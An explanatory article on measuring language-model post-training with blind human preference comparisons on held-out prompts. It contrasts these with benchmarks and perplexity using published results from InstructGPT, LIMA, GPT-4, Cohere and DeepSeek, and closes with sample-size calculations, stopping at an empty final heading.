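# Human preference comparisons on held-out prompts as an evaluation of post-training, compared with academic benchmarks

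## What is a preference comparison on held-out prompts?

In a preference comparison, people read two language models' answers to the same prompt, without seeing the models' names, and say which answer is better. A model's win rate is the share of these judgements in its favour. Developers use the method mainly to find out whether a new version of an assistant answers better than the old version or a competitor's assistant. Held-out prompts are prompts that the developer reserves for evaluation and does not use to train the model or to choose between versions of it.

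Developers build such assistants in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The model can then continue a text fluently, but it may follow a question with more questions, because its training text contains many lists of questions. Post-training is all the later training, which turns the model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to give answers that people are likely to prefer.

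Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For a text of N tokens, it equals exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i given the tokens before it. At a perplexity of 20, the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, usually based on a known correct answer. MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, is among the best known. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* reproduces an MMLU question on GDP per person in the United States in 1850 at 2011 prices, with options of about $300, $3,000, $8,000 and $15,000. A pre-trained model usually gets a few solved examples before the question, and a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options. A post-trained model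 now gets only the question and writes out an answer, from which a program extracts the letter, so neither method needs a human reader.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) mentions a request for a poem on roses and a lake in Shakespearean style. This request has no answer key. Two models may both write fourteen competent lines, and readers may still clearly prefer one poem. Somebody has to judge the responses to prompts like this, and according to Lambert, AI companies still use human side-by-side tests for what benchmarks cannot measure.

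### From prompts to a win rate

The evaluator first collects prompts that resemble what the model's users will ask. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta used a taxonomy of capabilities to collect about 7,000 prompts, roughly 10 percent easy, 30 percent medium and 60 percent hard. Meta's modelling teams had no access to these prompts. In a smaller study, *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), each team lead contributed 50 prompts that the team kept out of its training data. The assessors judged answers to everyone's prompts to guard against self-serving verdicts.

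Each model then generates one answer per prompt, under the same conditions. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta limited both context and answer to 1,000 tokens to keep the comparison with other open models fair, although its own models could handle 4,000. A program removes the models' names and shuffles which answer appears on the left, so that a rater's preference for one side does not benefit one model. The raters in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) compared responses A and B in a spreadsheet, and the key linking the letters to the systems stayed private until they had finished.

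The instruction given to raters determines what the win rate measures. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* asked raters "Which demonstrates the stated values better?", so a win there is not evidence that an answer is more accurate or more pleasant to read. If a developer asks only which answer is better, each rater decides how to weigh correctness against tone and length.

For each pair, the rater records a win, a loss or a tie, and the evaluator uses these records to calculate a win rate. Suppose a new version of an assistant is compared with the old version on 300 prompts, with one judgement per prompt, and gets 135 wins, 105 losses and 60 ties. If the evaluator drops the ties, the win rate is 135/240, or 56.3 percent. If each tie counts as half a win, it is (135 + 30)/300, or 55.0 percent. If the evaluator counts only wins but divides by all 300 judgements, it is 45 percent, which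 could look like a loss if reported without the old version's 35 percent.

Dropping ties and halving them always put the same model ahead in a single match. Write *m* for the preference margin, the win rate among decisive judgements (those that are not ties) minus one half, and *t* for the share of ties. The margin with ties as half is then (1 − *t*) × *m*: here 0.8 × 6.25 points, which gives the 5 points above one half. Across matches the two conventions can part. Let the new version also meet a competitor whose answers closely resemble its own, so that most pairs end in a tie:

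| Opponent | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 135 | 105 | 60 | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Competitor | 72 | 48 | 180 | 60.0% | 54.0% |

Dropping ties makes the competitor look like the weaker opponent, while counting each tie as half a win makes the old version look weaker. Published evaluations use both conventions. The Llama 3 results exclude ties, and so do the win rates in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, which reports the tie rate separately so that readers can convert between the two. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026), a study of simulated questioning by judges, reports both a strict win rate that counts only outright wins and a weighted one that gives partial credit for ties. The models ranked in nearly the same order under both, so the choice made little difference for that data, but this depends on the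 models having similar tie rates.

### One developer's protocol

Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, published its procedure in *Command A* (2025). Its annotators wrote most of the prompts from scratch, because competitors' models might have been trained on any published collection. They aimed for prompts with several demands, counting a request for a summary of a set length as two. After automatic filtering, about 800 single-turn prompts remained, of which 350 were general, 150 were on reasoning and 300 were on code.

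A rater sees one prompt and two answers in random order, scores each answer from 1 (flawed) to 5 (perfect), and may tick common failures. The rater then picks one of five verdicts: A much better, A slightly better, tie, B slightly better, or B much better. Cohere counts strong and weak preferences the same and counts a tie as half a win. About 65 annotators share a run of 800 prompts.

Developers mostly want the method for comparing versions of their own model, and the report includes such a comparison. Late in post-training, Cohere put the model through a "polishing" phase meant to improve its style and its fit with human preferences. The company tested both a checkpoint from before that phase and the final model against OpenAI's GPT-4o. The win rate rose from 43.2 to 50.4 percent on general prompts, from 41.4 to 51.4 on reasoning, and from 30.0 to 46.8 on code. The two versions were not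 compared directly with each other, so the difference between their win rates includes the chance error of both runs, though a rise of almost 17 points on 300 code prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. Cohere also tests its most promising candidates on these same prompts, so the set has some influence on which version the company chooses, and after enough rounds it would no longer be strictly held out.

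### Where protocols differ

Meta used a seven-point scale for Llama 3, with "about the same" in the middle and "much better" at each end, and counted a win only when the rater chose "better" or "much better", not "slightly better". Such a threshold can reverse a result. If 75 of the 135 wins in the example above were slight, and 35 of the 105 losses, then 60 clear wins stand against 70 clear losses, and the new version's win rate falls to 46.2 percent. The new version made many answers slightly better and a smaller number clearly worse. A two-way choice hides that pattern, and so does a graded scale if the developer publishes results for only one threshold. At Cohere, the full five-point scale gave the same ranking of models as the merged one, but the company keeps the finer scale because it helps annotators feel confident in their verdicts.

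A tie also doesn't show whether both responses were good or both were bad, a difference that matters a lot to a developer. *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) let raters mark a pair as "both good" or "both bad" but counted either as a tie. Cohere's separate scores from 1 to 5 distinguish the two cases.

Raters often disagree about which response is better. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* they agreed about 70 percent of the time. Having several people judge each pair shows which prompts divide raters, but it costs money that could pay for more prompts. *HEART* (2026), a test of emotional support, used 15 raters for every comparison on 300 dialogue histories. Collecting several verdicts also requires a rule for combining them. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* lets a preference outweigh a tie and counts two opposed preferences as a tie. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*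 instead pooled every assessor's verdict. Agreement on single prompts was low there, but as the paper points out, assessors can disagree on prompt after prompt and still favour the same model overall. A comparison of two models needs this overall agreement more than agreement on each prompt.

In most of these protocols, raters judge one answer to one message. To cover conversations, Meta's Llama 3 prompts included exchanges of 2 to 11 turns, and raters judged only the last answer. A history full of one model's phrasing might favor that model, so for *Llama 2* annotators built the histories in four ways: with ChatGPT, with Llama 2-Chat, with whichever of the two gave the better reply at each turn, or with both in alternation. The participants in *HAL* (2026) held live conversations of at least two turns with each of two chatbots before deciding which seemed more human. This is closer to real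 use, but the two conversations diverge after the first reply, so the rater no longer compares answers to the same prompt.

Raters can also bring their own prompts, as they do on Arena, the public site that ranks models by visitors' votes on pairs of answers from unnamed models. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes a similar arena for Basque that ran for 14 days. About 1,680 participants gave 12,890 verdicts, choosing A, B or a tie for content and again for quality of language. Because the votes were spread over many pairs of models, the organisers fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one score so that the difference between two scores predicts the win rate. An arena yields prompts that no developer could have prepared for, but the Basque one also drew some dishonest users, who voted in bulk to win rewards. Cohere preferred a fixed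 set of prompts for its internal work because a new model on Arena often needs several thousand ratings before its score is reliable, and because visitors' prompts tend towards simple topics.

### Why compare instead of grade?

Cohere's raters grade answers individually and also compare them, but the win rate uses only the comparison. The usual reason for this choice is that raters have different standards for what deserves a 4, and each rater's standard drifts over an afternoon. When a harsh rater compares two answers, the harshness applies to both and cancels out.

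In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. In each task, 100 people either gave numbers or compared pairs. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons by ordering them, then counted the errors. Direct comparison had a lower error rate in all seven tasks. The rate was 17 percent for comparing distances between cities, against 46 percent when people gave numbers, and 6 percent against 18 percent for areas of circles. Comparing was also faster in every task. For the distances, the median time was 84 seconds, against 305 seconds for giving numbers. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare by scoring each item in their heads and subtracting. They add that a comparison provides only one bit of information, so it is better than scoring only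 when its error rate is low enough.

The large gains came from tasks with a true numerical answer. Rating advertising taglines, the task most like judging a chatbot, has no true answer, so the "error" was the rate at which people contradicted each other, which was 29 percent when they compared and 31 percent when they scored. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) reports similarly small gains when professional translators judged the same texts by choosing the better of two translations instead of marking errors in one at a time. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.218 to 0.238 for Chinese to English and from 0.235 to 0.240 for English to German. Choosing cost about a third less but was worse at detecting subtle differences in quality. For open-ended text, speed and cost are therefore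 better arguments for comparing than accuracy is.

Comparing answers and rating them separately also measure somewhat different things. Bansal and colleagues collected both ratings and direct choices for 500 pairs of answers, and the two disagreed on 58 percent of the pairs, mostly where the answers were close in quality. The method also affected which system came out ahead. They built one system that selected its answers using comparison data and another that used ratings. When people compared answers, the first system led the base model by 11.2 points and the second by 5.3, but when people rated answers, the leads were 4 and 5 points. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) gives a possible reason, which is that placing answers side by side magnifies small differences in tone and style, although its evidence concerns language models as judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*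 (2025) found that even qualified human raters often contradict themselves when both answers are complex and good, as is normal when a developer compares two versions of a strong model.

### What the win rate respects

There is a more principled argument for the win rate. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, asked which scores make sense if the only data are prompts, pairs of answers and a verdict on each pair. They imposed two conditions. The score must respect preferences: with one prompt and one fixed answer from each side, it must rise whenever the probability that raters prefer the model's answer rises. It must also respect how often things occur. If 70 percent of prompts are of one kind and 30 percent of another, the overall score must be the average of the two scores in those proportions, and the same must hold for mixtures of the model's answers and of the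 opponent's. They proved that the only scores that meet both conditions have the form

score = average of *h*(*p*) over prompts, the model's answers and the opponent's answers,

where *p* is the probability that raters prefer the model's answer and *h* is any strictly increasing function. With *h*(*p*) = *p* this is the ordinary win rate. Other choices of *h* stretch some differences in probability and compress others.

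A score that violates the condition on preferences can rank a model highly even if people dislike all its answers. A score that violates the condition on frequency may reward a model for answers it rarely produces. Average reward is a borderline case. A reward model is trained on human judgements to predict which answer people will prefer, and its average score is a form of win rate only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that formula, if A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 70 percent of the time, A must beat C about 78 percent of the time, but real raters' preferences need not fit this pattern.

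The proof assumes that every verdict is a win or a loss, but its condition on frequency also affects how to count ties. Suppose the two rows of the table above represent two kinds of prompt, with 300 prompts of each kind and a single opponent. If ties count as half a win, the pooled win rate is 54.5 percent, midway between the rows' rates of 55 and 54 percent. If ties are dropped, the pooled rate is 57.5 percent, while the midpoint of the two rows is 58.1 percent, because the kind of prompt with fewer ties gets more weight. The property therefore holds when ties count as half a win, but not when they are dropped.

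The proof takes the prompts, the opponent and the raters as given, and the win rate can depend heavily on them. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Preview, Command A had a win rate of 47.2 percent on general prompts, 30.7 percent on reasoning and 38.3 percent on code. Its overall win rate is 40.8 percent when these categories are weighted by their number of prompts in Cohere's set, but it would be 45.9 percent for a product whose users sent 90 percent general requests, 5 percent reasoning and 5 percent code.

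The condition on frequency is a value judgment. Because it weights answers by how often they occur, a thousand slightly better answers can outweigh one disastrous answer. An evaluator who cares most about the worst thing a model will write has reason to reject the condition, and without it the proof does not support the win rate.

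## Why can benchmarks and perplexity miss what post-training changes?

Much of post-training adds few facts to a model and mainly changes how the model uses the facts it already has. A post-trained model follows the instruction, answers in a suitable format and tone, covers the whole question and refuses some requests. A multiple-choice score mostly reflects whether the model has the facts. Developers therefore have a reason to collect human judgements as well, even though a program can score a benchmark or calculate perplexity without paying anyone to read.

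The solved examples that a pre-trained model gets before a benchmark question make the changes from post-training harder to detect, because the examples have some of the same effects as post-training. When a program scores the model only by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, the model loses no marks for rambling, replying with another question or ignoring a word limit.

Suppose a pre-trained model picks the right answer to 70 percent of multiple-choice factual questions, but gives a usable reply to only 60 percent of bare questions. If the two are independent, users get a correct and usable answer to 0.7 × 0.6 = 42 percent of their questions. If post-training then raises the share of usable replies to 95 percent without adding any facts, that figure rises to 66.5 percent, while the multiple-choice score stays at 70 percent.

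An evaluator could instead ask both versions the bare question and use a program to find the answer letter in each reply. The score would then rise after post-training, but it would depend on format as well as knowledge. Lambert cites research in which a mismatched format lowered a model's score from 60 percent to nearly 0, so a large gain on such a test may only mean that the model has learned to put the letter where the program looks for it.

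### People preferred a smaller model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its pre-trained model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by contractors, trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of model answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gave the fine-tuned model's answers. They did this for models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). For the largest, this training took less than 2 percent of the computation used for pre-training.

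The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. About 40 contractors compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned only on written answers. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better against this baseline than the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In direct comparisons, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT was preferred to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 percent of the time, give or take 3 points.

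Part of that lead arose because GPT-3 did not treat the prompt as an instruction. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for text that, placed before the prompt, would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team kept the text with the highest reward-model score. When GPT-3 was given this text, InstructGPT's win rate against it fell from 85 to 71 percent. The added text therefore removed 14 of the 35 points by which InstructGPT had exceeded 50 percent, and training accounted for the rest. The contractors also marked specific faults, and their labels showed that InstructGPT more often attempted the right task and kept to explicit limits, such as a maximum of two paragraphs. When an answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made something up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

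InstructGPT had two possible advantages in this test. The raters' rankings had shaped the model, and customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT. To check the first, the team hired other contractors who had produced no training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters. The results also changed little on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3.

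Ouyang and colleagues then tested whether training on public academic tasks would serve customers as well. They fine-tuned one copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. FLAN and T0 are collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time. They preferred the FLAN model to the baseline 29.8 percent of the time and the T0 model to the baseline 26.8 percent of the time, although the baseline was trained on only about 13,000 prompts.

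The researchers' main explanation is that people who build public datasets choose tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and question answering. These made up about 18 percent of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57 percent. This breakdown suggests that a test made only of easily scored tasks covers a small part of what the customers wanted. However, the experiment concerns training data rather than test scores, and both InstructGPT and the baseline benefited from training on prompts from the same source as the test.

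RLHF even lowered GPT-3's scores on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which tests choosing a plausible continuation, and on French-to-English translation. A developer who looked only at these four public datasets would have kept the old model. The team reduced the losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning. The HellaSwag score then rose above GPT-3's, while the other three stayed below. The contractors' preferences hardly changed between the versions with and without this mixture, so in this case the benchmarks showed a real difference that the preference comparison did not.

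### Perplexity can rise as answers improve

Evaluators calculate an assistant's perplexity on a reference answer, usually written by a person, to a held-out prompt. The model doesn't generate its own answer. If the reference begins with a greeting but the model would have begun with the result, the model assigns the greeting a low probability and perplexity rises, however good its own answer would have been.

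A small example shows how far perplexity and quality can diverge. Suppose a request has four equally good answers, each a single token long, and the reference answers use all four equally often. Version A gives each good answer a probability of 0.2 and leaves 0.2 for bad answers. Version B gives one good answer a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. Then

perplexity of A = 1/0.2 = 5

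perplexity of B = exp(−(ln 0.97 + 3 ln 0.01)/4) ≈ 32

Version A gives a bad answer one time in five and version B never does, yet B's perplexity is more than six times as high. B assigns almost no probability to three acceptable answers, which raises its perplexity sharply because the logarithm drops steeply as a probability approaches zero. A user who wants one good answer would not notice that B almost never gives those three.

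When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' written answers, validation loss (the logarithm of perplexity on held-out examples) began to worsen after one pass through the training data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because further training improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, report a similar result for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model, which they fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. As training went on, the model's answers improved even though its perplexity rose on 2,000 reserved examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The researchers first noticed the improvement by reading the answers, then measured it by having ChatGPT grade their helpfulness from 1 to 6. The published scores therefore come from a model judge, whereas the InstructGPT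 finding includes human ratings. Because lower perplexity did not indicate better answers, Zhou and colleagues chose by hand among versions saved between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data, using the answers to 50 reserved prompts.

In pre-training, by contrast, the goal is to predict text, and the loss is very predictable. OpenAI reports in its announcement *GPT-4* (2023) that it accurately predicted the model's final loss on company code kept out of training, using models trained with 10,000 times less computation. RLHF has a different goal, so a developer has no reason to expect perplexity on someone else's answers to keep falling.

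### How much can a thousand examples change?

Zhou and colleagues propose a more general claim, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a small number of good examples should be enough to make a strong assistant, and scores on tests of knowledge should barely change.

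The researchers tested the claim with 300 prompts, 230 they wrote themselves and 70 they took from Reddit. Crowd workers compared an answer from the researchers' model, LIMA, with one from each of five rivals, and could say that neither was significantly better. LIMA's answer was as good or better in 43 percent of comparisons with GPT-4, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude, 58 percent with Google's Bard and 65 percent with OpenAI's DaVinci003. These figures include ties. Bard's answer was better than LIMA's in 42 percent of their comparisons, so Bard won more often than LIMA if more than 16 percent were ties. The researchers say that people typically preferred Bard.

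The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca, the fifth model compared with it, isolates post-training best. Both started from the same pre-trained LLaMa, so any difference in their answers had to come from fine-tuning. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, 52 times as many as LIMA, but people still tended to prefer LIMA's answers.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no dialogues, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After the team added 30 example dialogues and fine-tuned again, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent. Thirty dialogues can hold very few new facts, but they can show a model how to refer back to an earlier message, which a test made of single questions would never require.

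The test prompts were less independent of the training prompts than intended. Different groups of researchers wrote the two sets, but Zhou and colleagues admit that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that the data show some shared assumptions. Of 50 test prompts they examined, 43 had a training example in a somewhat related format. LIMA failed on 12 percent of those 50 and on 20 percent of a set of 20 prompts with no related example, but 20 prompts are too few to tell whether familiarity helped. Shared assumptions could have improved LIMA's results against the commercial models, though they would not explain why perplexity rose.

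### GPT-4's exams before and after RLHF

OpenAI gave GPT-4 the same exams before and after RLHF, and its average score was 73.7 percent before and 74.0 percent after (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Scores on individual exams rose or fell by large amounts, but the changes almost cancelled out. The multiple-choice exams came with worked examples, so the pre-RLHF model did not have to infer from the question alone that it should answer. In its announcement, OpenAI says that the pre-RLHF model otherwise needs careful prompting to answer questions at all, and that RLHF lowers exam results unless developers actively prevent it.

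According to the same report, people preferred GPT-4's answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on 70.2 percent of 5,214 prompts. This result and the flat exam average compare different pairs of models, so together they don't prove that people notice what exams miss. The exam averages compare GPT-4 before and after RLHF, while the preference figure compares two assistants that also differ in pre-training. Exams clearly separated those two assistants. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10 percent of test takers and GPT-3.5 around the bottom 10 percent, although OpenAI writes that the difference between them can be subtle in casual conversation. Neither result measures how often people would prefer GPT-4 after RLHF to GPT-4 before it. InstructGPT's direct comparison with GPT-3 is better evidence of how post-training affects people's preferences.

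GPT-4's results also include a benchmark that detected the change. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can distinguish facts from tempting falsehoods, such as common sayings that are untrue. Before RLHF, GPT-4 was only slightly better at this than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it was far better. A model can contain the right fact and still repeat a popular error because the error is common in its training text. RLHF discourages that habit, and TruthfulQA tests for it. A fixed test can therefore detect a change in behaviour if its questions call for that behaviour.

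### When post-training teaches checkable skills

The three studies date from 2022 and 2023, when post-training mostly aimed to make a model good at chat. Lambert describes how its aims have since widened, first to a mix of skills including mathematics and code, then to long reasoning and tool use, and now to whole pieces of professional work. Popular benchmarks have changed in the same way. Many of these tasks have answers that a program can check, and post-training can have an enormous effect on benchmarks for those tasks.

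*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives scores before and after such training. DeepSeek took a pre-trained model and applied reinforcement learning with no human judgements and no example answers. For each problem, the model wrote 16 solutions and a program checked the final result, or ran the code against test cases. Each solution then received a weight:

weight = (its reward − average reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

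Ignoring a separate reward for format, if 4 of the 16 solutions are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct solution then gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training makes the correct ones more probable. The resulting model, R1-Zero, raised its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where every answer is a number, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The low starting score may partly reflect trouble with the required format, but DeepSeek had set out to train the model to solve competition problems.

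R1-Zero was nevertheless a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built a second model, R1, in several stages and published scores for each:

| Version | Most recent training | MMLU | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples | 89.1 | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
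| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 91.2 | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general writing | 91.0 | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and preferences | 90.8 | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

AlpacaEval and ArenaHard imitate preference comparisons, with a model judge in place of people. From Dev1 to Dev2, training on reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points, but a developer who followed only AlpacaEval and ArenaHard would have undervalued it, because AlpacaEval gained less than 6 points and ArenaHard fell by almost 4. In the last stage, from Dev3 to R1, AlpacaEval gained 25.5 points and ArenaHard 16.7. A developer who followed only MMLU and AIME would have seen little reason for this stage, since AIME gained under 2 points and MMLU lost 0.2. That loss is within the noise, as Lambert reports a standard deviation of 0.22 points when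 his team repeated the test on the same models.

The gains in the last stage may look larger than they would to human raters. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by another of its models using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the training signal resembled the test. The last stage also improved some checkable results. IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can verify, such as a required length, rose from 78.1 to 83.3, and the model's competitive programming rating rose from 1746 to 2029.

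DeepSeek also rewarded its model for keeping its reasoning in one language to make the text easier to read, even though this slightly lowered the model's performance on benchmarks.

These gains on mathematics limit the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis but don't quite refute it. DeepSeek credits pre-training with much of the potential, because the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code. One way to examine the question is to measure pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If training only made a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, pass@1 would rise and pass@32 would stay about the same. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that both rose when researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, which suggests that the model could now solve problems it had previously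 failed in 32 attempts. It also found that models with a higher pass@*k* before the training generally had a higher one afterwards, so pre-training still mattered.

The benchmark also has to test what the training was meant to improve. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, reinforcement learning on mathematics left scores on six general benchmarks essentially unchanged, while fine-tuning on example solutions lowered them by 4 to 8 points on average. A developer who tracked only those six would have missed the improvement in mathematics.

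Even when a benchmark tests the skill being trained, its score can rise for another reason. Lambert cites experiments in which reinforcement learning with random rewards improved the benchmark scores of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because random rewards cannot teach mathematics, he concludes that the pre-training data must have contained the test questions. Benchmark scores also stop showing differences between models once they approach the maximum. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out in the same week of February 2026 with almost equal results on their main benchmarks. According to Lambert, people learned which model to use for which tasks by working with them.

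### What each method can be expected to detect

The useful distinction is therefore between changes that a test's questions call for and changes that they do not. For the main effects of post-training, this gives the following expectations:

| Change | Test with an answer key | Preference comparison |
|---|---|---|
| More factual knowledge | Detects it well | Detects it where raters notice errors |
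| Better tone, completeness or open-ended writing | Mostly misses it | Detects it well |
| Better obedience to exact limits | Detects it if a program can check the limit | Detects it if raters check the limit |
| Better mathematics or code | Detects it if the test matches the training | Detects it if raters can check the work |
| Loss of a skill that users seldom need | Detects it if a test for the skill exists | Mostly misses it |
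| Different refusals | Detects it if the test includes such requests | Depends on the prompts and the instructions |

Raters' expertise matters most for the technical rows. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip prompts they didn't know enough to judge, which avoids uninformed verdicts but also removes some of the hardest prompts from the win rate. Raters who do judge answers to these prompts may be swayed by style, which can also happen on easier prompts.

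How refusals are judged depends heavily on the evaluator's instructions. InstructGPT's contractors had to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A polite refusal of a dangerous request could therefore lose under the training instructions and win under the evaluation instructions. A fixed set of forbidden requests measures refusals more directly. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content.

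Benchmark scores and human preference comparisons can both miss changes in a model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80 percent of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 80 percent. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was highly calibrated after pre-training and less so after post-training. The exam average stayed flat despite this loss, because it counts correct answers regardless of the model's confidence. Human raters see only the text of one answer to each prompt, so they could not have detected the loss either. To detect such a change, an evaluator has to compare the model's probabilities on many questions with how often it was right.

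## How many judgements does it take to separate two models, and at what cost?

The number of judgements needed depends mainly on how often people prefer one model to the other. If they prefer the new version in 70 percent of decisive judgements, 66 judgements will usually be enough to show it. If they prefer it in 52 percent, the evaluator needs about 6,570. The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, so evaluators can compare the two methods on equal terms.

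### From a margin to a sample size

Suppose the evaluator collects *n* decisive judgements, and each one favours the new version with probability ½ + δ, where δ is the preference margin. Even if the two versions are equally good, the observed win rate will vary around one half by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√*n*). At the customary 5 percent significance level, the evaluator therefore declares a difference only when the observed rate is more than 1.96 standard deviations from one half, and will wrongly declare one between equal versions one time in twenty. That risk applies to a single planned comparison and grows when a developer tries many variants and keeps the winner.

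A real difference can also go undetected, because an unlucky batch of judgements falls short of the threshold. Statistical power is the chance that an evaluation detects a difference of a given size if it exists. For 90 percent power, the true margin has to lie 1.28 standard deviations beyond the threshold, so δ = (1.96 + 1.28)/(2√*n*). Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / 4δ² ≈ 2.63/δ²

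where α is the significance level, 1 − β is the power, and z with a subscript *q* is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability *q*. A win rate of 70 percent needs about 66 decisive judgements, 60 percent needs 263, 55 percent needs 1,051 and 52 percent needs about 6,570. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

A few hundred judgements are often enough because post-training can have very large effects. For InstructGPT's 85 percent win rate against GPT-3, the formula gives only about 22 judgements, though the approximation is rough for so small a sample. OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts, about 80 times as many as the 70.2 percent win rate required. With 300 decisive judgements, one for each of LIMA's test prompts, an evaluator can reliably detect a win rate of about 59 percent or more.

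The assistant's 135 wins, 105 losses and 60 ties do not show a statistically significant lead. Excluding ties, its win rate is 56.3 percent, which is 1.94 standard deviations above one half and just under the threshold of 1.96. If 56.3 percent is the true rate, an evaluation with 240 decisive judgements has a 49 percent chance of detecting the difference, and a 90 percent chance would require about 673. The developer should report that the test was too small, because the result is poor evidence that the versions are equal.

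Detecting a difference takes fewer judgements than measuring its size. A win rate of 60 percent from 263 judgements has a 95 percent confidence interval from 54 to 66 percent, so the developer knows which version people prefer but has only a rough idea of how strongly. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 2 points would take about 2,400 judgements.

### The same calculation for a benchmark

When two models answer the same benchmark, the questions that both get right or both get wrong do not affect the difference between their scores. Let *d* be the share of questions on which exactly one model is right, and Δ the difference between the two scores. The difference on a single question is +1, −1 or 0, with a variance of about *d*, and the required number of questions is

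*n* ≈ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² *d* / Δ²

With 5 percent significance and 90 percent power, detecting a gain of one percentage point takes about 10,500 questions if the models differ on 10 percent of them. Detecting a gain of ten points takes about 210 questions if the models differ on 20 percent.

A preference comparison without ties is a special case of this formula, with *d* = 1 and Δ = 2δ. In the one-point example, the models differ on about 1,050 of the 10,500 questions, and the better model is right on 55 percent of those. Human raters would need the same number of decisive results to establish a 55 percent win rate. An evaluation's sensitivity therefore depends on the size of the effect and the share of prompts on which it registers a difference, and showing answers in pairs does not by itself make it more sensitive.

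Post-training that improves tone or completeness changes nearly every answer, so human raters prefer one model's answer on most prompts, but it turns few multiple-choice answers from wrong to right. GPT-4's exam average rose 0.3 points after RLHF, and confirming that rise would have taken about 117,000 questions if the two versions differed on 10 percent of them. When training targets what a benchmark tests, the benchmark needs fewer items than human comparison does. R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME, and about 18 problems were enough to detect the gain if it differed from the pre-trained model on 65 percent of them.

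### How noisy are benchmark scores?

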